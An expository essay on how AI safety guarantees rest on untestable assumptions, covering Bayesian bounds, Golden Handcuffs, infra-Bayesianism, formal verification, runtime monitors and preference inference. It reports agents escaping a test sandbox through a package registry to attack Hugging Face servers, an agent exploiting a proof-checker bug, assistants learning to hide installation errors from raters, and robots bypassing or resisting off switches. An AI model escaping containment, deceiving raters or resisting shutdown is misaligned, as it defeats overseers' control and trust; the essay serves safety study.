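The argument for accuracy starts from a prior that gives every causal model, written as a program, a probability above zero. It assumes that at least one of these models is correct, that the data become informative enough about the true causes as they accumulate, and that training brings the predictor close to the Bayesian posterior. It also assumes that every future variable follows a mechanism that already governs some past variable. The assumption that a correct model is included has some support, because programs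 of unlimited length can express every known scientific theory. The assumption about future variables is plausible for physics, but harder to judge for something like a future market full of AI agents.

The safety argument counts a predictor as dangerous if using it, behind a guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. It sorts predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are random, and let C be the largest factor by which training increases the share in any band. Then at every step of training,

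Pr(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C · R.

The proof averages over the bands, each of which has a dangerous share of at most C · R. If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the limit is one in a thousand. If C is a million, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out because no share can exceed 1.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If each misjudgement had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They call the figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the errors could have a common cause, such as a single misunderstanding of how people become dependent on a chatbot.

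They argue that C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. They concede that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice, and that experiments could refute the claim that R is small but not certify it. The claim about R is therefore untestable, like a bound on an RKHS norm.

The C · R theorem does not require the true model to be in the prior, but it measures danger by the Bayesian posterior instead of the true probabilities. If the posterior gives almost no weight to models that include a hazard, a predictor that causes the hazard can still count as safe. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not establish whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. They also have to assume that an exact Bayesian predictor behind the guardrail would stay within the risk limit.

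### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a prior that deliberately includes disasters. Its idealised agent has a universal prior, which covers every environment that a computer program can simulate and halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its program. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. Whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor, human or AI, chooses the action. A mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from it.

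The safety proof, leaving constants aside, is this:

1. Let E be an event that has not happened yet and that a program of K bits can recognise.
2. The prior includes an environment that behaves normally until E happens and then pays −L for ever. Its weight is at least about 2^−K of the normal environment's weight.
3. Until E happens, both environments predict the same observations, so no amount of data can reduce this share.
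4. After an action that triggers E, the expected value is therefore at most 1 − (L + 1) · 2^−K. This is below −1 if L is at least 2 · 2^K.
5. The agent chooses for itself only when its best action has an expected value above −1, so it never triggers E before a mentor does.

Here, rival explanations that predict the same data make the agent cautious, although they are usually an obstacle to a guarantee. The safety proof requires the prior to contain the disaster environments, which a universal prior does automatically. The proof does not use the assumption that the prior also contains the true environment.

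The performance results do require the true environment to be among the hypotheses. If its prior weight is w and real rewards are never negative, the expected number of steps on which the agent defers for safety is at most L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w), where γ is the agent's discount factor. For K = 20, γ = 0.99 and a true environment with a 100-bit description, this limit is about 15 billion steps. Each additional bit in the description of E doubles the limit.

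K is easier to bound than most quantities in this field, because any program that recognises E gives an upper limit on K. But the program must recognise the catastrophe from the record of actions and observations, and nobody has a short program that recognises an event such as people losing control of an AI system. The mentors must also never cause E. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the agent is uncomputable, that it avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, and that it might build a successor without the handcuffs.

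### An agent smaller than its world

An agent that is part of the world cannot contain a complete model of it. *Embedded Agency* explains that such a model would have to include the agent in every detail, so the agent's model of itself would be as big as the whole agent, with no room for anything else. In games between agents that predict each other, realizability can also be logically inconsistent as well as unrealistic. Similarly, no map of an unfinished road can be correct if the builders read it and then build the road differently. Randomised "reflective oracles" avoid the inconsistency, but this approach gives the agents unlimited computing power.

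Learning does not always require a full simulation, as a reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* objected. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group whose members are all connected to each other or the size of the largest group with no connections between its members. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks, but a single query on ten points that are all connected to each other identifies the function, because the first would return 10 and the second 1. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that it is very unlikely that a set of hypotheses can be written down, can feasibly be learned and contains an exact description of the universe.

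A short program might still describe the universe exactly. *Embedded Agency* allows that an agent could know the true physics and starting conditions but be unable to work out most of their consequences. The true model would then be in the prior, as LawZero's argument assumes, but an agent that could not compute the model's predictions could not compare them with the data.

### What a broad prior secures

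A universal prior gives one guarantee that needs no assumption about the truth. Each prediction's score is −ln of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower totals are better. A Bayesian learner's total score exceeds that of any hypothesis h in its prior by at most ln(1/π(h)), where π(h) is the prior probability of h. For the learner with two coins, the limit is ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, however many tosses follow. With a universal prior, the learner's total exceeds that of any predictor that takes 100 bits to describe by at most about 69 nats, however long it runs. The guarantee is relative to the hypotheses in the prior, so if they all predict badly, the learner may too.

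A universal prior can also learn part of a pattern. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a 2011 theorem about sequences in which every second bit is 1 and the other bits follow any pattern, even an uncomputable one. The learner approaches certainty that each of the fixed bits will be 1. When the post appeared, it was still unknown whether this extends to a noisy version, where every second bit is only more likely to be 1 than 0.

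No comparable guarantee covers actions. According to *Embedded Agency*, the known optimality results for the actions of AIXI, the idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a universal prior, all assume realizability. An agent observes only the results of the action it took, whereas a predictor observes the next bit regardless of its prediction.

*Performance guarantees* gives an example of what can go wrong. Each round, an agent can accept a small loss or avoid it, and its choice has no effect on what it observes. But the observations happen to spell out, in Morse code, a promise of a long-lasting reward if the agent keeps accepting the loss. With a suitable prior, the agent does so. The reward never comes, and a new message follows with an apology and a promise of more. This can continue for a substantial part of the agent's life. The prior has to be contrived, and the post leaves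 open whether a universal prior would protect the agent.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of a research agenda by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, replaces each single distribution with a set of distributions. The learner in the coin example could hypothesize that the chance of heads is between 30% and 80%. This is true of the fair coin, although it is less precise than "50%". The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across all the distributions in the set. If heads were harmful, for example, the agent would plan for an 80% chance of heads.

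*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows the difference with a bet. Omega, a very good predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance of "yes", and asks a player one of them. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice has nothing to do with the answers expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But Omega asks a question the player will get wrong if there is one. The player therefore wins only when both answers would have been right, a quarter of the time, and loses 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian player whose set includes every way Omega might choose declines the bet.

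The theory also has results about learning, stated in terms of regret, the gap between an agent's loss and the loss of the best policy. In the infra-Bayesian version, both policies face an imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution that the true hypothesis allows. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves upper limits on this regret for repeated choices, under certain natural classes of hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent, for simple problems whose state doesn't change, and reports that it had lower worst-case regret than classical learners.

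The approach weakens realizability without removing it. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), for instance, still requires the opponent to choose the true hypothesis from the learner's list. Adding the set of all possible distributions to the list would guarantee that one hypothesis contains the truth, but that hypothesis would give the learner nothing to plan with. A useful hypothesis has to exclude some distributions, and the true one may be among them.

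*Performance guarantees* concludes that the provable guarantees improve on the classical ones but are "pretty weak". One of its examples shows both the improvement and the weakness. Bad observations arrive on every round whose number is square-free, meaning not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1, which is about 61% of rounds. Suppose the agent has no hypothesis for this pattern, but has one under which rounds divisible by 4 or 9 are good and the rest are unconstrained. Under this hypothesis, the opponent could make 67% of rounds bad. If the agent had a damaging habit of misbehaving whenever it saw the square-free pattern, the opponent would settle for 61% bad rounds to exploit the habit, and the agent's regret would be high. Low regret therefore rules out the habit, even though no hypothesis describes the pattern exactly.

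This protection disappears if no hypothesis comes close to the truth. The post gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, and none of its hypotheses explains why a hostile opponent would allow so much good luck. The regret bound no longer restricts what the agent does, so it may touch the stove. The post argues that to prevent this, the agent would need a very broad collection of very detailed hypotheses, enough to explain most of the good things that happen to it, even though infra-Bayesianism was supposed to make such detail unnecessary.

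A defender of the theory replied in the comments that an agent which touches the stove is exploring, as chemists did when they played with dangerous substances. The critic answered that this agent had already seen the stove burn many times. The defender accepted that a regret bound does not by itself rule out touching the stove, but said that natural algorithms would do it only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile. The defender proposed a stricter requirement to exclude the behaviour, but soon withdrew it as incoherent. On the amount of detail, the defender thought it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and practical, since simple deep-learning algorithms already work across many domains.

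The reply about natural algorithms is reasonable, but it is a prediction about which algorithms people will use, and a safety guarantee needs a theorem that excludes the dangerous ones. Exploration is also acceptable only if the agent survives it. The learning theorems, both classical and infra-Bayesian, assume there are no traps, which are actions with irreversible consequences. Suppose the left button brings permanent success and the right button permanent ruin in one possible world, and the reverse is true in another. No policy has low regret in both worlds, even though the agent's hypotheses include the true one.

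## The assumption that a world model covers what can happen

If a proof about an AI system relies on a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, it covers only events that the model allows. The proof can fail if the model leaves out something that can happen, much as a Bayesian learner goes wrong when the truth is missing from its hypotheses. This matters most for guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) defined in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

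### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The approach has three parts. The world model predicts the effects of each of the AI system's outputs. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example that a vehicle never touches a pedestrian. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification in every situation the model allows. It produces either a proof that other people can check or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

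The verifier can also check the AI system's outputs one at a time, so that a proposed action is taken only if the verifier approves it. Nobody then needs to understand the system's internal workings. In either arrangement, the proof shows that the system or its output meets the specification relative to the world model, but not that the model describes the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data comes near the bottom, a causal model that experts have fully audited ranks higher, and a model proved to agree with the laws of physics ranks higher still. Zou (2026) explains in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that learned models predict well but usually leave out the operating assumptions and limits on which a safety claim depends. For example, a model may have learned that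 collisions are more common in poor visibility without representing how safety changes as a car's sensors degrade.

### Over-approximation

Let W(s, a) be the set of states that could really follow if the system takes action a in state s, and let M(s, a) be the set that the model allows. The model is a sound over-approximation if

W(s, a) ⊆ M(s, a) for every s and a.

A world model that covers what can happen includes every path the world can take, and perhaps others. If no path in the model leads to harm, no real path does either. The model can therefore be vague, as long as it includes every real path.

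Suppose a controller fills a tank that overflows at 100 litres. It reads the level once a minute. If the level is at most 90 litres, it opens the inlet valve for the next minute, and otherwise it keeps the valve shut. The inlet usually delivers 6 litres a minute, but the engineers' model cautiously allows anything from 0 to 8. The proof of safety is short:

1. The tank starts with at most 98 litres.
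2. After a reading of 90 or less, the open valve adds at most 8 litres, so the level reaches at most 98.
3. After a reading above 90, the valve is shut and the level cannot rise.
4. The level therefore never exceeds 98 litres, however long the controller runs.

The proof is correct, but the real valve closes slowly and lets through another half-minute's flow after the signal to shut. At 6 litres a minute, a reading of 90 leads to 96 litres and then 99, so an operator who watches only for overflows sees nothing wrong. Later the water pressure rises and the inlet delivers 8 litres a minute, a rate the model allows. The level goes from 90 to 98 and then to 102.

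Engineers who know about the slow valve can add it to the model and lower the threshold to 85 litres, which keeps the level at or below 97 litres. Guarding against effects they don't know about is harder. If the model allows any amount of water to arrive at any time, no controller can be proved safe. The model therefore has to exclude some events, and each exclusion is an untestable assumption.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the chance of model error in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million and one step a second, this lower bound is about 92% after a day and 7% after 30 days.

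The value of ε also needs evidence. By the 3/n rule, about three million independent steps without an error would support an ε of one in a million with 95% confidence, provided that later steps resemble the tested ones. A capable planner may break that condition if it searches for high-reward plans that pass the verifier, because it may settle on actions whose dangers the model does not include.

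### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Hatfield-Dodds also objected that even small AI models are far too large for verification tools, but this objection is weaker if the verifier checks only outputs.

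Other critics focus on biology and human behaviour, where nobody has complete rules or enough data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI system that could verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit for any genetic sequence. The critics reply that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person requires simulating the person. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 simulated minutes of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds said a similar proposal for DNA synthesis machines required "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

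A supporter of the programme has replied in print that a safety proof needs a sound bound, not an exact prediction. For example, to show that a virus cannot infect people, a verifier could compare every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it into a cell. This rule would also ban some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a human body.

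The reply deals with the objection about precision, but completeness is still a problem. The check is sound only if the list of surface proteins is complete, the test for interactions never misses one, and the sequence can do harm only by entering cells through those proteins. The last condition would fail if somebody used the sequence to make a toxin instead.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for people to build an accurate model of it. However, a proof needs a model that covers every path, while a planner needs to predict only the path it intends to take and can correct mistakes along the way. Dalrymple and colleagues are more convincing when they say that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions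 are easier to criticise, but they can still be false.

The two sides disagree more about the programme as a whole than about particular uses. The published reply concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what individual people do. Dalrymple and colleagues would handle people by giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and checking the specification against all of them. But if the model allows a chatbot's reader to respond in any way a human could, some of those responses are harmful, so no message meets the specification. If the model excludes those responses, the guarantee depends on a psychological assumption that a persuasive AI system might make false.

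Narrow devices are much better candidates for formal guarantees. One of the paper's examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If engineers define those pathogens by a fixed list of sequences, they can prove this from the machine and its software alone, without a theory of disease. The proof doesn't cover pathogens missing from the list. Power grids are an intermediate case because engineers understand the physics but must assume limits on demand, weather and simultaneous breakdowns.

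### Verified software

Software is the most favourable case, because engineers design computers to behave like a simple mathematical model. The proof for the seL4 kernel still assumes that the hardware behaves as modelled and that the specification expresses what its users need. There is good evidence that such proofs are useful in practice. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

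However, hardware can depart from its model. In some memory chips, a program that repeatedly reads one row of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory changes only when a program writes to it does not cover these flips. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

AI has made such proofs much less work to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026).

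EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of proofs about 239 entry points, the places where test programs feed input to a library. The proofs establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, on specified inputs smaller than 64 MB. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. But a library that never crashes can still return wrong results, and other software may call it in ways that the test programs do not.

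The proofs also assume a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor, but many real computers use x86 processors, which need different machine code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes x86 as notably harder to model but much more widely used. The announcement presents a machine-checked proof covering the entire run of one x86 Linux program, which Leip believes is the first published. Engineers can therefore work to remove the limit imposed by the processor model.

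As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in the assumptions. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of abstractions. They welcome a case in which Claude translated software into formal mathematics and produced 16 sets of fixes, but note that this does not establish that the code is correct. A bug found this way is real even if the model is incomplete, but a guarantee fails if the model omits even one important thing.

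### Four conditions on any safety proof

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, identify four conditions that a safety proof depends on and does not itself establish:

- the proof checker accepts only valid proofs;
- the mathematical theory behind the proof is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its opposite;
- the formal definitions capture what people mean by safety;
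- the deployed system can do nothing that the model cannot.

A proof checker can itself have bugs. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that an AI system's mistakes in writing proofs do not matter, because a small, verified checker will reject them. In 2026, however, the developers of Lean, a leading proof checker, fixed several bugs in its core. An OpenAI agent had found two ways to use one of them to prove a false statement. Since everything follows from a contradiction, an AI system could use such a bug to "prove" any system safe. Checking each proof again with an independent program reduces this risk.

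If a theory proves that no input ever causes a violation, its consistency is enough to make that claim true in the model, even if some other things it proves are false. If some input did cause a violation, anyone could turn a record of that run into a proof of the violation, and the theory would contradict itself. No consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, but assuming it once supports every such proof in the theory, and logicians have studied consistency for a century.

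The match between a world model and the deployed system has to be checked each time. In July 2026, AI agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran code on dozens of its servers. They got out through a package registry, the one component with limited internet access. OpenAI had tested the environment on the assumption that the registry only fetched software packages, but the agents could also make it send other requests. Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on a world model with this assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped. Like the slow valve, the registry did not behave as the model assumed, but in this case the agents were also searching for a way out.

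Kang and Kim think that many proofs can share all the conditions except this match. That is plausible for a definition such as "never writes outside its own memory", but much less so for "harm to a person", which engineers would have to redefine for each use.

### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has a £59 million programme on these methods called Safeguarded AI. Its original 2024 plan was to show that AI operating under mathematical guarantees could do valuable work where mistakes are dangerous. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

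The programme has since changed direction. ARIA (2025) said it had stopped the machine-learning part because it expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon anyway. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, says the £18 million set aside for that part went to tools for modelling and verification. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned second phase of applications to physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. In 2026 it invited teams to build and verify security-critical components, or to attack them. The programme will finish at the end of 2027.

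This move towards software fits the critics' view of where proofs work best, but ARIA attributes it to AI advancing faster than it had projected and to international agreement on gatekeepers becoming less likely. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices. As AI systems do more of the proving, he expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme also funds ways for people to audit them, such as by revealing counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

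### Checking the model while the system runs

A runtime monitor compares what the world model allows with what sensors record, and transfers control to a backup system if the two disagree. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such monitors. The backup must be able to bring the system to a safe state, because switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic, for example, would be dangerous. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee is only as good as the world model and a monitor partially tests that model. One critic objected that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were believable.

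In the tank example, a monitor can detect the model's error before the pressure increases and the tank overflows. On an ordinary day, the level rises by 3 litres after the signal to shut the valve, but the model allows no rise.

Some designs use the backup to make the proof easier. The verifier checks only that, over the next few steps, the system will stay in states from which the backup can recover. This avoids predicting the distant future, but the engineers still need a world model to work out which states are recoverable.

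Sometimes the first sign of an error comes too late for any backup to help. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 64 metres to stop on a dry road if it slows by 7 metres per second every second. On ice, it might slow by only 1 metre per second every second and need 450 metres. If the model assumes a dry road and the car starts braking 100 metres from an obstacle, the monitor may detect the ice as soon as the wheels slip, but the car cannot stop in time.

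Errors in probabilities take longer to detect. Suppose the model puts the chance of an accident at one in 1,000 per trip, but the true chance is one in 100. The model gives about a 10% chance of at least one accident in the first 100 trips, so a single accident in that period would not be very surprising. The monitor would usually need two or three accidents for strong evidence of an error.

A monitor also misses anything its sensors do not record, such as traffic through a channel nobody thought to watch. If an AI system behaves as the model predicts until it can do something irreversible, the first mismatch the monitor detects may be the disaster.

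## Assumptions about how human feedback reflects human values

Nobody can write a safety specification that covers everything people value, so developers often train systems to infer values from what people do or how they rate the systems' outputs. This inference needs a regularity assumption, a rule that links values to behaviour.

### Noisy rationality and the Bradley-Terry model

Under noisy rationality, people usually choose the better option, and they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If option a has value Q(a) to a person, then

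Pr(the person chooses a) = e^(Q(a)/β) / Σ e^(Q(b)/β),

where the sum covers all the options b. The temperature β sets the amount of noise. As β approaches zero the person always picks the best option, and as β grows the choices become random. With β = 1, someone choosing between a meal worth 3 and a meal worth 1 picks the better one 88% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry model is the standard rule for comparisons. A rater who compares two texts with values r(A) and r(B) prefers A with probability

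1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The Bradley-Terry model is noisy rationality with two options and β = 1. Developers use it in reverse to train reward models, inferring values from raters' choices. If raters prefer text A to text B 73% of the time, the inferred value of A is 1 higher than that of B. If the model is correct, unlimited comparisons determine the value of every text, apart from a constant added to all of them. Inverse reinforcement learning similarly uses a record of somebody's behaviour to infer a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a value.

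### Wanting tea, or wanting coffee and always choosing badly

Suppose someone takes tea every time they are offered tea or coffee. They could want tea and choose well, or want coffee and always pick the drink they want less. Both explanations predict tea at every offer, so further offers cannot distinguish them, but a machine that accepted the second would serve coffee. The same ambiguity remains when choices are noisy. In a Boltzmann choice model, someone who takes tea 88% of the time could value tea 2 more than coffee and have a rationality parameter of β = 1, or value it 2 less and have β = −1.

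Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's behaviour does not determine their reward function. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward. Watching the person in more situations does not remove this ambiguity. Whatever a machine does after observing the person, some reward function that fits the behaviour gives it at least half the greatest possible regret.

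The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Armstrong and Mindermann show why this fails:

1. Every explanation has to produce the person's behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. Some absurd explanations come close to this minimum. For example, the person wants nothing and acts by rote, or the person's only wish at each moment is to do exactly what they do.
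3. In any explanation, reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only a few extra lines of code and leaves the behaviour unchanged.
4. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot separate a sensible account of what someone wants from its exact opposite.

The argument holds only if the programming language can express these operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones because it must record every bias and its strength. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and a full account would have to include that difference. The problem of reversed values remains even if the sensible account is not longer.

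People judge each other's wants every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. An obvious one is that people usually get what they want when the choice is easy. Hardly anyone would dispute that a person who chooses tea wants tea, but the assumption does not settle whether a gambler who returns to the casino every night wants to gamble. A longer record of visits would not settle it either. Inferring what people want always requires some assumption about how they choose, though it can be weaker than noisy rationality. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), for instance, infers rewards from someone who is still learning how to act.

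### How wrong the rule can be

Every simple rule about human choice is false in detail, so a guarantee depends on which errors in the rule the inference can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works this out for the common rules, assuming unlimited data. An algorithm that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error. One that assumes noisy rationality still finds the best policy even if the person follows a different rule, as long as that rule gives every action some chance and makes the best actions the most likely.

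Knowing the best policy is often not enough, because a system may be unable to follow it and have to choose among worse ones. An algorithm that assumes noisy rationality can use the wrong value of β and still rank all policies correctly, but that is the only error it can tolerate, and the person's true β must be the same in every situation. Suppose someone chooses food carefully (β = 0.5) and insurance carelessly (β = 4). If the better meal is worth 1 more and the better insurance plan is worth 4 more, an algorithm that assumes β = 1 infers differences of 2 and 1, and wrongly concludes that the person cares more about the meal.

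None of the standard rules tolerates a wrong discount factor, the number γ by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that a nearly correct γ would give nearly correct results. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that it need not. The reason is a change to the reward function called potential shaping:

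1. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.
2. A person with discount factor γ behaves exactly as before. Over a whole sequence of moves the additions cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state, which no choice can alter.
3. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.99 therefore cannot tell from behaviour whether the reward function contains such additions, however large they are.
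4. If the person's true discount factor is 0.98, the additions do not cancel. Each arrival in s′ leaves a surplus of 0.01 · Φ(s′). With Φ(s′) = 1,000 the surplus is 10, which would swamp ordinary rewards between 0 and 1.

A reward function inferred from a person's behaviour can fit that behaviour perfectly and still rank policies very differently from the person's own values. Skalse and Abate measure this error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. If the algorithm assumes a discount factor that differs at all from the person's, it cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. The same is true if it is slightly wrong about the effects of the person's actions.

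Tiny errors in the observed behaviour can be even worse. Under noisy rationality, and every other rule in which behaviour changes continuously with reward, the reward error can be arbitrarily close to 1 no matter how strict the limit on those errors. For example, a very noisy person (β = 1,000) who values A 10 more than B chooses A 50.25% of the time. A slight habit of clicking on the right-hand option could lower this to 49.75%, and the algorithm would infer that they prefer B.

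These theorems concern the worst case. If the person chose A 88% of the time, the same habit would hardly matter, and an algorithm that favours small rewards might never add 1,000 to anything. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of the bad cases. But the restricted set would have to contain the true reward function, which is the realizability assumption.

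### Raters who see only part of the outcome

Even a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly can only compare what they see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software while the rater reads the log. The assistant can run the installation normally, run it with error messages suppressed, or not try. If the log does not mention the installation, the assistant may have skipped it, or the installation may have failed with the error hidden.

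To see what training would favour, suppose that a successful installation is worth 10, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −8 (because it is harder to fix) and no attempt 0. Half of all attempts succeed. A rater who sees a silent log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, and so values the log at −0.8.

| Assistant's policy | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
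| Install, errors shown | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install, errors hidden | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Do not try | 0 | −0.8 |

Training on the ratings therefore favours hiding errors, unless the rater thinks a silent log means a hidden failure at least 62.5% of the time. Below that threshold, neither the log nor the ratings reveal the failure, since the ratings improve as the software gets worse.

Lang and colleagues proved that this pattern is general when what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened. If the policy that looks best to the rater isn't the truly best one, then compared with the best policy it makes the rater overestimate the results more (deceptive inflation), gives up real value to make the rater underestimate them less (overjustification), or does both. For example, a student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan next week's.

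A developer who knew exactly what raters believe on seeing each log could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases and found that the correction led to the best policy in three, one of them by luck. It failed in the fourth because the feedback did not determine the rater's values. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the developer cannot tell from the ratings whether the rater minds the suppression. Where the feedback does determine the values, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. This result is more hopeful than those of Skalse and Abate, although errors in the assumed beliefs can be greatly magnified when the feedback only just determines the values.

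Ratings can also mislead when a feature that raters liked stops correlating with quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which training on a reward lowers the true rate of acceptable outputs, even though the reward looked predictive on the training data.

### The off-switch game under a wrong model

One well-known safety argument relies directly on a rule for how people choose. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a robot that is designed to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

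Suppose the robot gives the action a 90% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 9 on average if the person always decides correctly, because the person blocks the action when it is bad. The theorem is that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person is rational, and is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad.

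If the person decides wrongly 20% of the time, waiting is still worth 6.2, and it remains the robot's best choice until the error rate reaches about 36%. But if the robot's model leaves out the bad case, the robot is certain that the action is worth 10. Waiting for a person who errs 1% of the time is then worth 9.9, so the robot bypasses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to later work.

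*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and infers the person's preferences from them. If its model of those preferences is correct, the ideal robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot can do worse. Suppose a car's model of its passenger includes only travel time, and the passenger orders the second-fastest of three routes because it has the fewest bends. No preference about travel time makes that route best, so the car will never take it. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, while robots whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the true model.

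*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the only error is a wrong sign. CIRL is the framework behind the off-switch game. An action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. A programming mistake has a 10% chance of making the system use 2 + 52θ instead. In the 5% of cases where θ = 1 and the mistake is present, the system calculates a value of 54 and the person gets −50. These cases alone lower the average by 2.5, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the person gives.

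A shutdown button does not fix the faulty formula. Under that formula, continuing scores higher than shutting down for either value of θ, so the system treats a shutdown order as a mistake by a noisily rational person. Hard-coding obedience to the button restores a positive average, but only until the system finds a way around the button. One of the main reasons to want an off switch is that the system's beliefs may be wrong, but Carey points out that the earlier theorems do not apply in this case because they require the system's beliefs about θ to be correct.

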